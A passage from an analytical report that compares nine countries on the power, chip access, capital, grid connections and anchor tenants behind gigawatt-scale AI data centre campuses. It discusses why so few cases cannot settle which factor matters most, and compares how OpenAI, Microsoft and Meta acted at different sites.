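| Canada | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes, since 2026 | Under construction |
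| France | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | First phase under construction |
| Norway | Partly | Yes | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | None; up to 520 MW planned |
| United Kingdom | No | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | None under construction |
| South Korea | No | No | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | None under construction |
| Japan | Partly | No | No | Yes | Unclear | Yes | No | None under construction |

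The last three entries in the final column mean that no such campus is publicly known.

Every country has a "yes" for capital, so capital, measured this roughly, can't explain the differences between them. Chip access separates China from the rest but doesn't distinguish Texas from Britain or Japan.

The anchor tenant column matches the outcomes most closely, partly because a company that commits to a gigawatt usually starts building soon afterward. The commitment is therefore an early stage of the campus as well as a cause of it. It may also depend on the other columns, since Meta would not have committed to Alberta without its 970 MW.

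The five countries that have started building a gigawatt campus also all have plentiful energy of their own. Britain, South Korea and Japan, which haven't started one, rely heavily on imported gas. But these countries also have slow grid connections and no tenant, so the table can't show which of the three problems matters most.

### What can nine countries prove?

Cheap power isn't enough to produce a gigawatt campus, since Norway has cheap power but no such campus. Generation, land and state direction together aren't enough either. China has all three, but its largest confirmed AI sites are a fraction of the size of Colossus 2. Comprehensive state planning, as in Abu Dhabi, and grids with a comfortable surplus aren't necessary, since the only confirmed gigawatt campuses are in the United States and they depended on neither.

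Nine countries are too few to show how much each factor matters. With seven factors, each either present or absent, there are 128 possible combinations, and the table has at most nine of them. The factors also tend to occur together. The United States has cheap gas, the hyperscalers, the leading AI developers and many separate grids, so nobody can observe what would happen if it lost just one of these.

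The countries aren't independent cases either, because a few American companies make many of the decisions. Microsoft is in Wisconsin, Atlanta, Abilene, West Texas and Narvik, and withdrew from Loughton. OpenAI is a customer in Abilene and Abu Dhabi. In the same month of 2026, it paused its British project and lost its place in Norway. Both changes may have happened because OpenAI was cutting its spending, not because of conditions in the two countries.

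Comparing what the same company did in different places is more useful, because its finances and its access to chips stay roughly the same. Three such comparisons are possible:

- OpenAI cited energy costs when it paused Stargate UK. But it also failed to sign a contract in Norway, where power was cheap, which makes it less likely that electricity prices decided the British case.
- Microsoft dealt with Nscale in both Britain and Norway. It withdrew from Loughton over the grid delay, but it rented more chips at Narvik, where it expects to use them from 2027. The date of the power supply is the clearest difference between the two sites, although Norwegian power is also cheaper.
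- Meta began a 1 GW campus in Indiana in February 2026, five months before the one in Alberta. Reuters' *Meta begins construction of $10 billion Indiana data center* (2026) gives a cost close to the US$9 billion for Alberta. Once Meta had a grid allocation, it was evidently willing to build at the same scale and for a similar price in Canada.

The comparisons with OpenAI and Microsoft involve sites well below a gigawatt. The Meta comparison involves a gigawatt-scale campus, but Alberta had room for only one, while Meta has several under way in the United States.

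Timing is another difficulty, because every country in the table is still changing. If Meta and RTE keep to their schedules, Canada could have a campus of about a gigawatt by 2030 and France one of 700 MW. The lack of such campuses in 2026 would then look like a delay of a few years. The Chinese sites could also fill up as Huawei makes more chips. Britain, South Korea and Japan are harder to judge, because none of them is known to have a gigawatt project far enough along to suggest that they are only delayed.
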